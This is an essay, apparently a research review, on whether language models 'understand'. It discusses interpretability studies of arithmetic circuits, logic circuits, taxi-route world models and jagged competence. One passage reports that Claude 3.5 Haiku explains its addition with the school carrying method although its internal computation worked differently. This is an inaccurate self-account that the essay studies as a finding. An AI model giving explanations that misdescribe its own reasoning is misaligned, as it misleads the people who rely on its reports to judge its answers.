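Nikankin and colleagues found a less tidy method in Llama-3, a general language model from Meta. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), the model does arithmetic with a collection of partial rules, each of which responds only to a limited range of numbers. In models that add this way, some rules determine whether the sum is even, some its last digit and others its approximate size. The answer is the number that best fits these rules.

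*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the last digits of the two numbers. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

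Claude's explanation correctly describes how to add, but not how Claude itself added. A pupil who explains carrying correctly has usually just done it, which is why teachers ask pupils to show their working. Claude's explanation and calculation come from different mechanisms, so a good explanation is weaker evidence of how it calculated.

Claude's method shouldn't be dismissed for being crude. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 off, combined with the right last digit, always gives the right sum. The faulty adding program described earlier also used partial rules, but its rules didn't cover some sums. Researchers therefore have to check whether a method's rules together cover every case, which they can't tell from finding one crude rule.

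### Sound and shallow mechanisms together

Queloz and Beckmann argue that findings like these undermine the assumption that understanding has a single location in a model. They compare a model to a jury with new members every day. Each day's jurors read the notes on the table and add their own, some expert and some superficial. On the last day, the jury has to give one verdict. They call such a system "polyphonic", meaning many-voiced.

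On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry". The model's internal parts must mirror the subject well enough to give reliably correct answers, the case must activate them in the right way, and they must control the answer.

A model can therefore contain a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly. Researchers found a circuit that correctly determines whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the argument's statements can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations" than an equally valid one whose statements are plausible. A model can also answer correctly using an unsound mechanism. A version of GPT-2 that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative depended partly on the actors' names, and replacing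 a name often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its mechanisms are) from its hold (how reliably those mechanisms control the answer). This suggests that a model's profile could be jagged either because it has only shallow rules or because it uses a good method only some of the time. Both kinds of model could get the same scores, but the first would need to learn more, while the second might only need a chance to reason before it answers.

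### Whether to stop talking about understanding

Some researchers would rather drop the word "understanding". They say that a language model multiplies matrices and matches statistical patterns, and that using the word for this only misleads people.

Queloz and Beckmann reply with the example of a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. Knowing that the model matches patterns doesn't help her, because that is true of good and bad diagnoses alike. She needs to know whether the patterns follow the causes of the disease or just the wording of medical texts. They argue that this is a question about understanding, even if she doesn't use the word. The model's past success rate is not enough either, because she would need to know which past cases were like this one, and that depends on what disease the patient has.

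Lindsey and colleagues checked something like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. It had activated a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight. When they suppressed that feature, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted its alternative diagnosis.

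The doctor example shows that people need to distinguish sound processes from unsound ones, but it is less convincing as a defence of the word "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in terms of sound circuitry, so their opponents could talk about sound circuitry instead. That would also avoid the expectations we bring from dealing with people, which Queloz and Beckmann think are unsafe to apply to models.

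The doctor could not carry out such a check herself anyway. Tracing shows only approximately how a model works, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that the largest models are too complex to analyze completely. They suggest developers could instead publish evidence about particular kinds of task.

### A map of Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied whether a network can predict well with a wrong picture of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each network predicted the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The networks found valid routes, usually the shortest ones. The most accurate network, which had trained on random walks through the streets, made legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes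 implied, it contained impossible streets and looked little like Manhattan. The networks also performed much worse when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the networks had not learned Manhattan's street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map inside the network trained on random wanderings. They could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal numbers at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. In one test, they edited those numbers to represent the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination. The network made the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases, and in none without the edit. It also internally represented the direction of the destination.

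Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network failed because it had a good map but lost track of its position on it. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of numbers, so it can mistake one intersection for another when the signal for the correct one is weak. The signal was weakest late in a ride when the destination was still far away, a situation that made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a stronger signal solved only part of that problem.

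Vafa's conclusion may still be right about networks trained on more direct routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared three kinds of training data:

| Training routes | Intersections they could read reliably | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes (smaller network) | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Roughly shortest routes | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings | 99.6% | 63.1% |

The last two networks have the same design. Someone who only sees direct routes has less need of a full map than someone who wanders everywhere. The low figures don't prove that the first two networks had no map, since a probe can test for the wrong thing, but their failure on detours also suggests they had none. Some of the original networks may also have needed more training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on this task generally keeps improving after the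 single pass through the data that Vafa and colleagues used.

In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They trained a transformer to predict orbits, which it did well, but it did not apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to related physics problems. This test has the same limitation as the original taxi study, because a network might contain something useful and fail to use it. The result is less surprising than the taxi one, because people can also predict orbits without understanding gravity. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

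### Learning only what the task needs

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests how much a network learns about a subject when its task depends on only part of that subject. In an artificial game, each board has four numbers distributed among five slots, and only the first slot matters. A high total there turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and anything in between leaves it alone. The switch affects the odds that the next board will be high or low.

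Tsiokos trained small networks only to predict what kind of board would come next, which required the total of the first slot. A simple probe could then read that total from the networks 97–98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots only 5–10% of the time, so the networks had learned little about the totals the task didn't require.

The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. That is the difference between the odds with the switch on and with it off, so the networks did as badly as if they had mistaken one setting for the other. They also tended to misjudge boards whose first total was close to a cut-off. Giving them the exact totals prevented most of these misjudgements but not every failure.

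The experiment covers one invented game and very small networks, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. A probe shows only that a number can be read from the network, not that the network uses it. Still, anyone who knew the rules of the game could have predicted which total the networks would learn.

### Whether the same task produces the same mechanism

Researchers can inspect a network only after training it. To tell in advance which tasks require understanding, they would have to know that a task reliably produces the same kind of mechanism, even in systems nobody has built yet.

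Some evidence suggests that different networks learn similar internal methods and representations. Nanda's networks consistently learned a general method in repeated training runs with a penalty on large parameters. Different language models trained on Othello formed similar internal representations of the board. Some general language models represent numbers on circles, as Nanda's small network did.

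But small changes to a network can lead it to learn a different method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks very similar to Nanda's often add in another way, which it calls the Pizza algorithm. Which method a network learns depends on its width and on how strongly it uses attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one network can contain both. It also describes a dispute about networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. One team thought it had found a universal method, but another examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different one.

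The 2025 paper proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm lies behind the methods for modular addition. If so, whether the methods count as different depends partly on how closely one looks. But a more abstract description is less useful to a forecaster, because mistakes often depend on details it leaves out.

A single network may have several ways of doing the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task with all the others switched off. They repeated the search, discouraging the reuse of connections, and found several sets with little overlap, each able to do the task on its own. However, a set that works when everything else is off may not be what the network normally uses. They also found that minor changes to the search method gave different sets, so some of the variety may come from the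 method.

The taxi study is stronger evidence that a task does not determine the mechanism. Two networks of the same design learned to predict turns in the same city, and researchers could find a nearly complete map in one but not in the other. The networks were trained on different routes, so a forecaster would have to know both the task and the routes.

Researchers have also guessed wrong about mechanisms. Llama-3.1-8B has a circular representation of the twelve months, and they expected it to use this for questions like "What month is eight months after June?" Queloz and Beckmann report that it instead treats June as 6, adds 8 with the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 into February. This is a compact, general adder, whereas Nikankin and colleagues described a closely related model as using many partial rules. The two teams may have found different mechanisms or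 described similar ones at different levels of detail.

If networks perform a task in different ways, that does not by itself refute the claim that the task requires understanding. The Clock and the Pizza are both methods for adding, and someone who credits one network with understanding could credit the other too. Inspection can disprove such a claim by revealing a shortcut like the film-review classifier's, but it cannot prove the claim, because we can inspect only systems that exist.

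Inspection is more useful for predicting how an existing model will perform. Anyone who knew how the taxi network loses track of its position could predict trouble on long rides before seeing one. For a model that does not exist yet, the information it will need may be easier to predict than how it will use that information. All three taxi networks in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison had an internal compass, although only one had a readable map. A forecaster could have worked out from the task that a network would need the direction of the destination, but not that the best of the three would have a good map and lose track of its position on it.
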